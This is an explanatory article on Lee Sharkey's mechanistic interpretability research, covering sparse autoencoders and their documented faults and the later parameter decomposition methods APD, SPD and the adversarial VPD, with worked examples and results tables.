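# Lee Sharkey on sparse dictionary learning and parameter decomposition

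## Sparse autoencoders: the 2022 report and the faults found later

Lee Sharkey is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal parts of a neural network to work out the algorithms it has learned. According to his page at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, he was a research engineer at Conjecture and a co-founder of Apollo Research, both AI safety organisations, and is now a principal investigator at the interpretability company Goodfire. In 2022 he and two colleagues proposed using sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping concepts inside a network. He later came to think that the method has deep faults, and he has recently been working to replace it.

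### Parameters, activations and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers set during training that determine what the network computes, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network produces internally while processing an input, so they change from one input to the next. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a block of neurons called an MLP. Both read from and write to a running vector called the residual stream.

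Reading a network one neuron at a time works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One likely cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often modelled as a direction in the space of its activations. A 256-dimensional space can hold only 256 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. The network can use these extra directions for features with very little interference, as long as only a few features are active at once. Each neuron then takes part in many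 features. Older tools such as principal component analysis cannot separate these features because they find at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, divides reverse engineering into three steps, whether the object is an engine, a program or a neural network. The engineer splits the object into simpler parts, forms hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then tests those hypotheses. If they fail, the engineer must improve either the hypotheses or the original split. Sparse autoencoders are used for the splitting step. If they identify a part that the network doesn't have, even a good description of that part is of little use.

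### The 2022 report

Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge set out the method in December 2022, in Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. An autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce its own input. Theirs takes a vector x of h activations and computes

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dc

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector c holds J coefficients, and the matrix D is the dictionary: its J columns are the learned directions, each of length one. J can be larger than h, which is how the method finds more features than dimensions. Training minimises the loss

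L = (1/h) ‖x − x̂‖² + (α/J) Σ |cⱼ|

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is weighted by α and pushes most of the coefficients to zero by penalizing their total size. Neither term measures whether the learned features are the true ones, and the three researchers thought it quite possible that the autoencoder would reconstruct its input well with the wrong features.

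To find out, they made artificial activations for which they knew the answer. They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions. Each data point was a sum of a few of these, about 5 on average, with strengths between 0 and 1, and some features came up more often than others. Their recovery score was the mean max cosine similarity. For each true direction F it takes the most similar learned direction, then averages over all G true directions:

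MMCS = (1/G) Σ max cos(Dⱼ, F), with the maximum taken over j

A score of 1 means that every true feature has an exact match in the dictionary.

The autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely when α was between about 0.03 and 0.3, including with dictionaries from one to eight times the true size. When α was too low, it reconstructed the data well but missed the features, so low reconstruction error did not prove that it had found them. Larger dictionaries also needed larger values of α. Sharkey later traced some of the trouble with these settings to his mistake of dividing the penalty by J, which weakens the pressure on each coefficient as the dictionary grows.

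The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the team devised three tests that don't require knowing them and checked these tests on the toy data. They counted dead units, which are dictionary entries that never activate and which appear when the dictionary or the penalty is too large. They looked for a flat stretch in the two parts of the loss as α increased. They also compared dictionaries of different sizes, reasoning that dictionaries must agree if they are correct but can be wrong in many different ways.

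The results on the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters looked quite different from those on the toy data. Even a dictionary of 102,400 entries had no dead units, the loss curves had no clear peaks, and the similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. The researchers suggested that the dictionaries might be too small or the training too short. Another possible reason they gave was that the toy data had only twice as many features as dimensions and no background noise. They also suggested that real features might not be single fixed directions.

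The absence of dead units, even in the largest dictionary, also suggested that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream held more than 100,000 features. If so, extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training those models. The report called this evidence very weak, but the estimate spread more widely than its authors wanted.

An update followed in April 2023, based on the slides *Minor sparse coding update* by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge. The toy data in the slides had eight times as many features as dimensions, and the language model was smaller than before, with a residual stream of 16 dimensions. The toy and real results now looked much more alike, and the method seemed to work on a real, though very small, network. The team blamed the earlier mismatch on severely undertrained autoencoders. They very tentatively estimated that the layer held 512 to 1,024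 features, of which roughly 600 were easy to label. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to the 9 in years such as 19xx. In a random sample of 31 dictionary entries, the researchers marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that fired on both equations and brain anatomy.

In a later comment on the report, Sharkey guessed that it had given research on superposition "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months of progress". He regretted including the 100,000 figure because many people had read too much into it despite the hedging. He thought it would have been better to leave out the number, or the language model results altogether. His estimate of the time saved seems fair, because researchers at Anthropic were already training similar autoencoders when the report came out.

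### The work of 2023

Two teams applied the method to more realistic models in 2023. Sharkey supervised one of them and co-authored its paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023). The team studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mostly in the residual stream. To score thousands of features without reading each one, they used GPT-4 to describe a feature from text on which it was highly active, then GPT-3.5 to predict the feature's activity on other text from that description. The interpretability score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. In the early layers, autoencoder features scored far above individual neurons, random directions and principal components, but the advantage shrank with depth and had almost gone by the last layer.

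Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the model does. In a task where the model has to complete a sentence such as "Alice gave a snack to" with the right name, they could shift its answer towards a different name by editing fewer autoencoder features than principal components. However, when they replaced the activations of one layer in Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. In MLP layers, many dictionary entries also became inactive, so a dictionary twice the size of the layer could end up with fewer than half of its entries active enough to be scored.

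The other team, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, decomposed the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features trained on 8 billion activation vectors. They acknowledged the earlier interim reports and the Cunningham paper as independent work on the same approach, and described their autoencoder as similar to the one Sharkey's team had used. They preferred it to more sophisticated dictionary learning algorithms because it can handle very large datasets, and because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

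### Shrunken coefficients

Sharkey's retrospective comment listed four unsolved problems, and *Open Problems* later gave a longer list. The easiest to demonstrate is that the L1 penalty makes coefficients too small. Suppose the correct coefficient is 2 and the autoencoder's estimate is x, with loss (2 − x)² + |x|. An estimate of 2 gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2, while 1.5 gives 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. For positive x the slope of the loss is −2(2 − x) + 1, which is zero at x = 1.5, so the estimate that minimizes the loss is 25% too small.

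Benjamin Wright, working in Sharkey's group at MATS, derived the general rule in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024). Each coefficient shrinks by a constant amount that depends on the penalty, and a feature weaker than that amount disappears. He found that reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations in every layer of Pythia-70M except the last. He then froze the part of the autoencoder that determines when features activate and retrained the rest without the penalty, which closed about 24% of the gap in perplexity.

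This fault is also the easiest to repair. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed an autoencoder that chooses directions and estimates their strength separately. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients.

### Feature splitting

As a dictionary grows, a broad feature tends to split into narrow ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "math", which may split into "algebra" and "geometry". The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a text activates a "math" direction and a perpendicular "algebra" direction, each with strength 1. Using a separate dictionary entry for each gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single entry pointing along their sum reconstructs the activation just as well, with a penalty of only √2, about 1.41. The general "math" entry can then not activate on algebra texts, although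 its top examples still make it look like a clean feature for mathematics. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found a different fault in small dictionaries. In *Feature Hedging*, they report that an autoencoder with fewer entries than there are true features mixes together features that tend to co-occur. At the other extreme, Sharkey and colleagues point out that a dictionary could become so large and sparse that it assigns one entry to each data point, which explains nothing. They conclude that sparsity is a poor proxy for interpretability once training optimizes for it strongly enough, though they add that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem.

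*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the best case that feature splitting is a passing stage. It assumes that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, and proves that a growing dictionary, trained with suitable sparsity, should recover these features roughly from most to least common. A parent feature lost to splitting would then return once the dictionary has room for both it and its children. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 entries on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in the 4,000-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger one, and in some hierarchies parent features did vanish and come back.

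This is close to the comparison between dictionaries that gave a disappointing 0.4 in the 2022 report, so the result weakens the charge that features are unstable. But the evidence comes from the final embeddings of whole texts, where there is no later layer to use the features, and a direction can be stable across dictionaries without playing any part in a network's computation.

### Directions the network may not use

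Sharkey's more basic objection is that an autoencoder finds directions that are separable in the activations, which may not be the units the network works with. The ordinary training loss rewards only sparse reconstruction and does not measure how later layers use the result. Sharkey and colleagues add that the method assumes concepts are directions, which in at least some networks is true of only some concepts. The dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. Autoencoders trained on general web text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data have one.

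The dictionary also leaves out information that affects the model's performance. When OpenAI researchers inserted the reconstructions of a 16-million-entry autoencoder into GPT-4, its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Part of this error is predictable from the activations, so it is not all random noise. Covering a whole model would also take a lot of computing power, since a dictionary usually has more parameters than the layer it describes. Nobody had publicly done it for every part of a model when the review appeared, and it is unclear how much computing power it would take relative to training the model.

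High interpretability scores alone do not show that an autoencoder has found computation the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. In many settings, and most clearly in the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models, even though a random network has learned nothing. But features in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those in the random models mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the usual scores than against the autoencoders.

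In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) returned to toy data and the 2022 recovery measure, but made the problem much harder, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were far more common than others, as in real data, three of four modern designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, though they captured about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of coefficients for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. The success of 2022 therefore owed a good deal to an easy setting, but TopK's results show that the harder task was not impossible and that the choice of design matters greatly.

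On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that kept their directions or activation patterns at or near random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour. However, one of the main baselines let directions move up to about 37 degrees from their starting point (a cosine similarity of 0.8), which leaves room for real learning and makes the comparison slightly less damning.

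### Tests on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead tested whether autoencoders help with a practical task. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, including requests disguised in ways that were absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

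The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of this and negative results from other groups. One of those groups, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple baselines could match autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising, such as spotting poor data. Smith and colleagues did not call the method useless, since it had helped them notice misleading patterns in their own dataset.

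Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the inference. He argued that even a perfect decomposition might not yield classifiers that generalise better than a linear probe, so the experiment did not test the hypothesis that matters. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on many failures, and that such a large gap still implied that the autoencoder had missed the right concept. Marks was happy to treat autoencoders as a fancy form of clustering, loosely linked to the model's mechanisms. He granted that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model should revise their views substantially.

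Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, make a narrower case for the method. They argue that the failures come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting harmful intent or making a model more flattering. Autoencoders do better when the researcher is looking for unknown concepts, for instance what makes people click on a headline. This distinction is plausible and fits most of the evidence, but it does little for Sharkey's original purpose, because a list of suggestive concepts can be very useful to a social scientist without correctly dividing the network into its working parts.

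### Interactions and attention

Even a perfect list of features would not show how they produce one another, so Cunningham and colleagues had to work this out separately. To explain a feature that predicts closing brackets, they collected 20 passages on which it was active, switched off each feature in the previous layer in turn, and recorded which removals weakened it. They could then repeat the procedure one layer further back. This works, but it is laborious and the results depend on the chosen passages. Sharkey and colleagues also note that a dictionary treats features as an unordered collection, although their positions relative to one another seem to carry meaning. Related features often sit in recognisable arrangements, which the dictionary does not explain.

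Attention is a further problem for sparse autoencoders, which were developed for features that overlap within one layer of neurons. A transformer may spread a single representation over several attention heads or several layers. It is not obvious how to train a dictionary that captures the whole representation, or how to turn the result into a causal account of what the heads do.

Sharkey built his later work on an objection that underlies both difficulties. A sparse autoencoder analyzes only activations, which are the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms. The mechanisms themselves are in the parameters, so he proposes decomposing those instead.

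## Splitting up parameters instead of activations

A network doesn't need all of its parameters on every input. If a weight multiplies an activation that is zero, or feeds a neuron that the ReLU then sets to zero, removing the weight doesn't change the output on that input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains that it should be possible to find, for each input, the part of the parameters that is necessary and sufficient for the output. If many inputs need the same parts together, those parts may belong to one mechanism. For instance, weights that store the fact that the sky is blue should matter only on inputs where the network uses that fact.

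Written out as one long list, the parameters form a single vector θ. A parameter component is another vector of the same length, and the components add up to the original:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Parameter decomposition can divide a single weight among several components, rather than sorting whole weights into groups. A weight of 0.5 may be the sum of 0.8 in one component and −0.3 in another, and a component may include weights from several layers.

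Sharkey had the idea of looking for such vectors. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for a good set of these vectors, or components. The components must add up to the original parameters (faithfulness). Reproducing the output on any one input should require as few components as possible (minimality). Each component should involve as little machinery as possible, meaning few layers and low-rank matrices (simplicity). The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads from, so a rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction.

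Describing a network neuron by neuron is perfectly faithful, but it requires very many parts on each input. Treating the whole network as a single part is also faithful, but that part is as complicated as the network.

### Five features in two dimensions

A small test network called the toy model of superposition shows what a good answer looks like. It squeezes five inputs into two hidden numbers and then tries to recover them:

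x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and five columns, one column per input. Usually at most one input is nonzero. After training, the columns often point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Scaled to length one, they are roughly (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95).

Now split W into five matrices, each of which keeps one column and has zeros everywhere else. The third, with a semicolon between its rows, is

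Z₃ = [0, 0, −0.81, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0.59, 0, 0]

If only the third input is on, W and Z₃ produce the same hidden vector, (−0.81, 0.59), because the other four columns of W multiply zeros. Multiplying this vector by Wᵀ gives 1 for the third column, 0.31 for its two neighbours on the pentagon and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of about −0.31 or lower, followed by the ReLU, turns the four unwanted values into zeros. The network therefore gives the same output with Z₃ alone as with all of W.

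The five matrices add up to W, each has rank one, and a typical input needs only one of them. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, has the same limit as principal component analysis and would give only two pieces, because W has rank two. Two rank-one pieces would also add up to W, but *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an explainer from a 2025 research fellowship, points out that most inputs would then need both.

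### The shortest description

Braun and colleagues derive minimality and simplicity from the minimum description length principle, that the best description of data is the shortest. Here the description records which components the network uses on each input, and how strongly.

Suppose there are 1,024 components and recording one strength takes 8 bits. A full list of strengths costs 8,192 bits per input. If only five rank-one components are active, it is much cheaper to name those five. A name costs log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so the record takes 5 × (10 + 8) = 90 bits. A component of higher rank still needs only one name, but it needs a strength for each rank. With C components and α bits per strength, the length on input x is

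L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank of the component), summed over the active components

The first term counts the active components and the second adds up their ranks, so minimising L favours few, simple components.

The formula also determines when two pieces should count as one. Two rank-one pieces that are active together take 36 bits to describe if listed separately and 26 if merged. But on an input that needs only one of them, the merged version takes 26 bits instead of 18. Merging therefore shortens the description overall only if the two are active together often enough. The value of α sets the level of detail. At zero, everything merges back into the whole network, and at very large values every component has rank one.

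### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Gradient descent cannot minimise this length directly, because the number of active components and their ranks change in jumps. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method in the January 2025 paper, minimises smoother substitutes for it. APD starts with a set of vectors, each with as many entries as the network has parameters, and repeats the same steps over many batches of inputs.

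It begins by running the original network and estimating how much each component matters to the output. The estimate, called a gradient attribution, multiplies the slope of the output with respect to each parameter by the component's value for that parameter, then adds up the products. If the network has several outputs f₁, f₂ and so on, APD takes the root mean square over them:

A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of ( Σᵢ (∂f_o/∂θᵢ) P_{c,i} )² )

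APD then keeps the k components with the largest attributions, adds them together and runs the network again with only those parameters. In practice it makes this selection across a whole batch, so k is an average per input and need not be a whole number. Training adjusts the components to reduce

L = ‖θ − Σ P_c‖² + β D(original output, output from the top k) + α Σ |λ|^p

The first term enforces faithfulness. The second measures the distance D between the two outputs. In the third, the λs are the singular values of the matrices in the active components. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, and with p below 1 the penalty pushes the small ones towards zero. In some experiments the team also made the second run match some of the original's hidden activations, because the components might otherwise reach the right output by a different computation.

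APD recovered the five pieces of the pentagon model and did the same for a model with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The team also trained a network with 50 neurons to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 separate inputs, a task they called compressed computation. APD found components for all 100 functions. Switching off half of the components usually changed the output little if the relevant one was kept, but caused a large error if it was removed too. However, some components partly computed a second function, and this was more common when the 50 neurons were split between two layers.

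The method needed far too much memory for real models. Splitting a network of a million parameters into a thousand components means storing a billion numbers, and in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the network's size. The method was also very sensitive to its settings, above all k. When k was too small, single components took on two functions, and when it was too large, one function could spread over several components. Nobody would know the right value in advance for a language model. On a hand-built network that computes four trigonometric functions, small changes in the settings gave very different decompositions, and the one shown in the paper was a success hand-picked from many runs.

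### Stochastic parameter decomposition

The second method appeared in June 2025, when Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced most of this machinery. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activations point along V_c and writes that amount in the direction U_c. This deals with the memory problem, because a subcomponent of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million, and none for the other layers. There can be more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix, as the pentagon requires. The subcomponents are simple by construction, so SPD also drops the simplicity penalty, which had made APD's components too small. The drawback is that a mechanism with rank above one, or with parts in several layers,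 appears as separate subcomponents that someone has to group afterwards. In the toy models, the right groups were easy to see.

SPD also drops k and the gradient attributions. Instead, it gives each subcomponent a tiny neural network that predicts its causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1 that says how far the subcomponent is needed on the current input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

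m = g + (1 − g) r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1

An importance of 1 leaves the subcomponent untouched, 0 allows any amount of removal, and 0.95 allows the removal of up to 5%. The network runs with the masked subcomponents, and training compares its output with the original. The full loss is

L = faithfulness + β₁ D(original output, masked output) + β₂ (the same, masking one layer at a time) + β₃ Σ g^p

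The last term pushes every importance towards zero. The output terms push it back up wherever removal does damage.

Gradient attributions give only a first-order estimate of what removing a component would do, and they can be badly wrong, for example when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one word. SPD carries out the removals and measures the result. It also avoids having to guess k, the number of active components. Users still have to choose β₃, but the three researchers found that it needs much less precise tuning than k. Training is also steadier because nearly every subcomponent receives a learning signal on every input, whereas in APD only the top k did.

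### Why the masks are random

Suppose that on some input one component adds 3 to an output and another adds −3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that only removes them together would classify both as unnecessary. But removing just one shifts the output by 3, so both should count as needed. Braun and colleagues therefore define a component as inactive only if it can be removed partly or wholly, in any combination with the other inactive components, without changing the output.

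There are too many combinations to check them all, so SPD samples them. If SPD gives both components an importance of 0, their masks m₁ and m₂ vary independently and the output is off by 3(m₁ − m₂). The average squared error is then 9 × 1/6 = 1.5, which training can remove by raising both importances to 1.

The same condition blocks a way of cheating, which is to use specialist networks unrelated to how the original works, plus one leftover component that makes everything sum to the original's parameters. This decomposition is faithful, and on each input a single specialist reproduces the output. But if the leftover component has an importance of 0, random masks keep switching it partly on, which spoils the output.

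### What the two methods recovered

The table compares the results on the toy models. Direction match is the mean max cosine similarity from the 2022 report, applied to the columns of W. Length ratio is the length of the recovered columns divided by the length of the original columns. A perfect score is 1 for both.

| Toy model | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | direction match 0.998, length ratio 0.893 | 1.000 and 0.993 |
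| 40 features in 10 dimensions | direction match 0.996, length ratio 0.935 | 1.000 and 1.010 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, with an added identity matrix | failed | 5 subcomponents for W, 2 for the identity matrix |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | about 100 components in both the input and output matrices | 100 subcomponents in the input matrix, one rank-50 component in the output matrix |
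| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | struggled beyond two layers | 102 input components and one rank-51 output component, each across all three layers |

The third row is relevant to feature splitting. An identity matrix passes its input through unchanged. A transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, could keep adding narrower features to describe even this operation. SPD could have used 20 subcomponents but used only two, the fewest that can add up to a matrix of rank two. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* describes an alternative in which many subcomponents have directions arranged in a circle and only the one nearest to the input is switched on. Each input would then need one subcomponent instead of two, but random masks also switch on the others, which makes the output wrong.

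The fourth row corrects an earlier result. Braun and colleagues had reported that APD identified the true mechanisms, including about 100 in the output matrix. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey concluded that the output matrix is a single mechanism and that APD's result came from a bad choice of k. They had not been sure beforehand which answer was right. SPD's answer is more convincing because its pieces match the original weights more closely, but there was no independently known correct answer for this matrix. In the deeper networks, the results also varied with the random starting point.

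### Induction heads and GPT-2 small

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to attention. Its importance function takes the whole sequence as input instead of one position at a time, because a word can matter in one place and not in another, as with the two uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager".

Their first test was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. In each sequence, a special token appears once at a random place and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. The known solution is an induction head. The first layer marks the token that follows the special one, and the second layer looks up the marked token and copies it. SPD found this circuit, using one subcomponent in each of five of the six matrices it decomposed. The sixth, which carries the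 identity of the copied token, needed 11, plausibly because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The decomposed model reproduced the original's outputs almost exactly, but its attention pattern differed noticeably in the first layer (a divergence of 0.385, against 0.002 in the second).

They then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Together, the sentences activated 96 subcomponents. Two in the first MLP layer responded only to Bryant's name and one only to "Woods", and suppressing them made the model much less likely to predict the right sport. The edit worked only from athlete to sport, and the model still produced "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf.

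This is encouraging, but two sentences are very little data. A subcomponent that separates Bryant from Woods in this pair could do many other things on other text. However, a check on 100 made-up facts suggested that the edits were not purely fitted to single examples. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) say that the GPT-2 work covered a single layer, and that nobody had tested whether SPD's decompositions hold up when parts are removed in ways chosen to do as much damage as possible.

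### Doubts about the toy models

The compressed computation network turned out to be a poor test. Its 100 inputs enter and leave a 1,000-dimensional space along the same random directions, which are not quite perpendicular, so a little of each input leaks into the other outputs. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), Bhagat, Heimersheim and colleagues showed that the network's advantage over one that computes only 50 functions grows with the amount of leakage and disappears without it. The network seems to use the leakage instead of computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. Heimersheim had worked on APD, and the APD paper had already warned that the network might not be a true case of computation in superposition.

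A critic took the point further in the online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, arguing that the input matrix is easy to split into 100 pieces because it reads 100 independent directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. To the critic, the interesting part was the output matrix, where 50 neurons are shared among 100 functions, and SPD did not split it. The critic suspected that SPD could only find an obvious set of directions or return the entire matrix.

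One of the method's developers replied that SPD keeps a matrix whole only when the network applies it as one operation. He argued that a network computing in superposition should often do this with its output matrices, since reading out each result separately would add a lot of noise. He also said he had split a matrix in a tiny language model into more active subcomponents than it has rows or columns, though he called this very preliminary. He conceded that none of the paper's toy models showed this directly, and that the compressed computation model was "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped".

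The reply answers the claim that SPD cannot work, but the published evidence is weaker than it first looked. The pentagon model and its larger version still show that SPD can find more pieces than the rank of a matrix. They are also the cases where the right answer is easiest to work out by hand.

### Whether there are true mechanisms to find

Both methods assume that mechanisms add up in the parameters, so that removing one leaves the others intact. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity. Theoretical constructions for computing in superposition satisfy it approximately, but whether trained language models do is an empirical question. Both methods also favour mechanisms within a single layer, because the same computation needs more pieces when it is divided between layers.

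A real network may also have no definite set of mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) write that components meeting all the conditions would be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but note that this assumes true mechanisms exist outside toy models. The description-length formula gives some reason to doubt that they do, since the number of components depends on α, which the researcher chooses. A decomposition could still be useful if its parts predict what happens when someone removes or edits them, just as a biologist can study organs or cells without deciding which is the true division of the body.

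Redundancy is harder to deal with. If either of two mechanisms would be enough to produce the output, SPD can mark one as needed and the other as removable, even though the network runs both. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* lists this among its open questions, along with the possibility that a core set of mechanisms is active on every input. Removal could never separate them, because every input would use them all.

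## Parameter decomposition applied to a language model

The toy models did not show whether parameter decomposition would work on a network trained on ordinary text. In May 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues, in a project that Sharkey managed, published the first decomposition of a whole language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and predicted causal importances. It adds masks chosen to do as much damage as possible and a penalty on subcomponents that are needed often.

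### Masks chosen to do damage

SPD removes unneeded subcomponents by random amounts, which rarely produce the worst case. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0, and half of them add 0.01 to an output while the other half subtract 0.01. With random removal, the errors mostly cancel and the output is off by about 0.03. But removing all the negative ones and keeping all the positive ones shifts it by 0.5. When the team trained a decomposition with random removal alone, they could find removals that made the reconstruction worse than random.

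VPD therefore adds a second optimiser that works against the first. The mask is still m = g + (1 − g) r, where g is the causal importance, but only some masks now use random r values. For the others, gradient ascent adjusts r, between 0 and 1, to increase the difference between the masked network's output and the original's, while ordinary training adjusts the subcomponents and importances to reduce it. VPD keeps the random masks mainly because training can otherwise stall early on.

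An adversary that could choose new masks for every input would be too strict a test. In the example above, the contributions of 0.01 might be harmless interference from computations the network isn't really using, and such an adversary could always line them up. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same r values for a whole batch of text when they evaluate a decomposition, so it has to find faults that affect many inputs.

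### A penalty on frequent use

The second addition addresses a gap in SPD's notion of simplicity. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix, and SPD's training objective does not favor separating them. Sharkey noticed subcomponents that seemed to have one function when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

If s is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch (with each importance raised to a power p, as in SPD), the new penalty is proportional to

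s × log₂(1 + s)

Suppose a merged subcomponent is fully needed at 512 positions in a batch, and two separate ones would each be needed at 256. SPD's penalty is 512 either way. The new term is about 4,609 for the merged version and 4,099 for the two together, so it favours the split. The team chose this formula largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best.

### The lookup table

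Unneeded parts must be removable in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues justify this strict demand with an extreme version of the specialist-network cheat that SPD's masks already guard against. In this version, every training input gets its own component, and one leftover component makes up the rest of the network's weights. The result is a lookup table that can be built without looking inside the network and can't handle a new input.

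The fault appears as soon as someone combines two explanations. Let S₁ be the components needed on input x₁, and S₂ those needed on x₂. In a good decomposition, running the network with both sets should change little:

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁), and likewise for x₂

The lookup table fails this test because the component for x₂ interferes with the output on x₁. If a decomposition passes, researchers could combine explanations of single sentences into an account of, for instance, how the model closes brackets, and eventually of the whole model.

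### A four-layer model

The team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these ended up in use, and an average token position needed about 205. The network that predicts each subcomponent's importance is much larger than the model. The dimensions listed in the paper imply that it has about 540 million parameters, which helps explain why the method requires so much compute.

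The table shows how well the model predicts text when only some subcomponents are switched on. Lower loss is better. "Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of the original model's training compute needed to reach the same loss.

| What is switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed subcomponents, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
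| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column looks severe because loss falls slowly late in training, so a small rise in loss cancels a lot of progress. The autoencoder that OpenAI researchers inserted into GPT-4 recovered about 10% when it replaced a single layer, whereas VPD recovers 8 to 27% with every layer decomposed. This is a good result for VPD, but the comparison is rough because the two models are so different.

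The adversarial test went less well. The divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent on the masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents are therefore essential to the model. The adversary had to use the same settings across 128 passages, so noise in individual inputs is an unlikely explanation.

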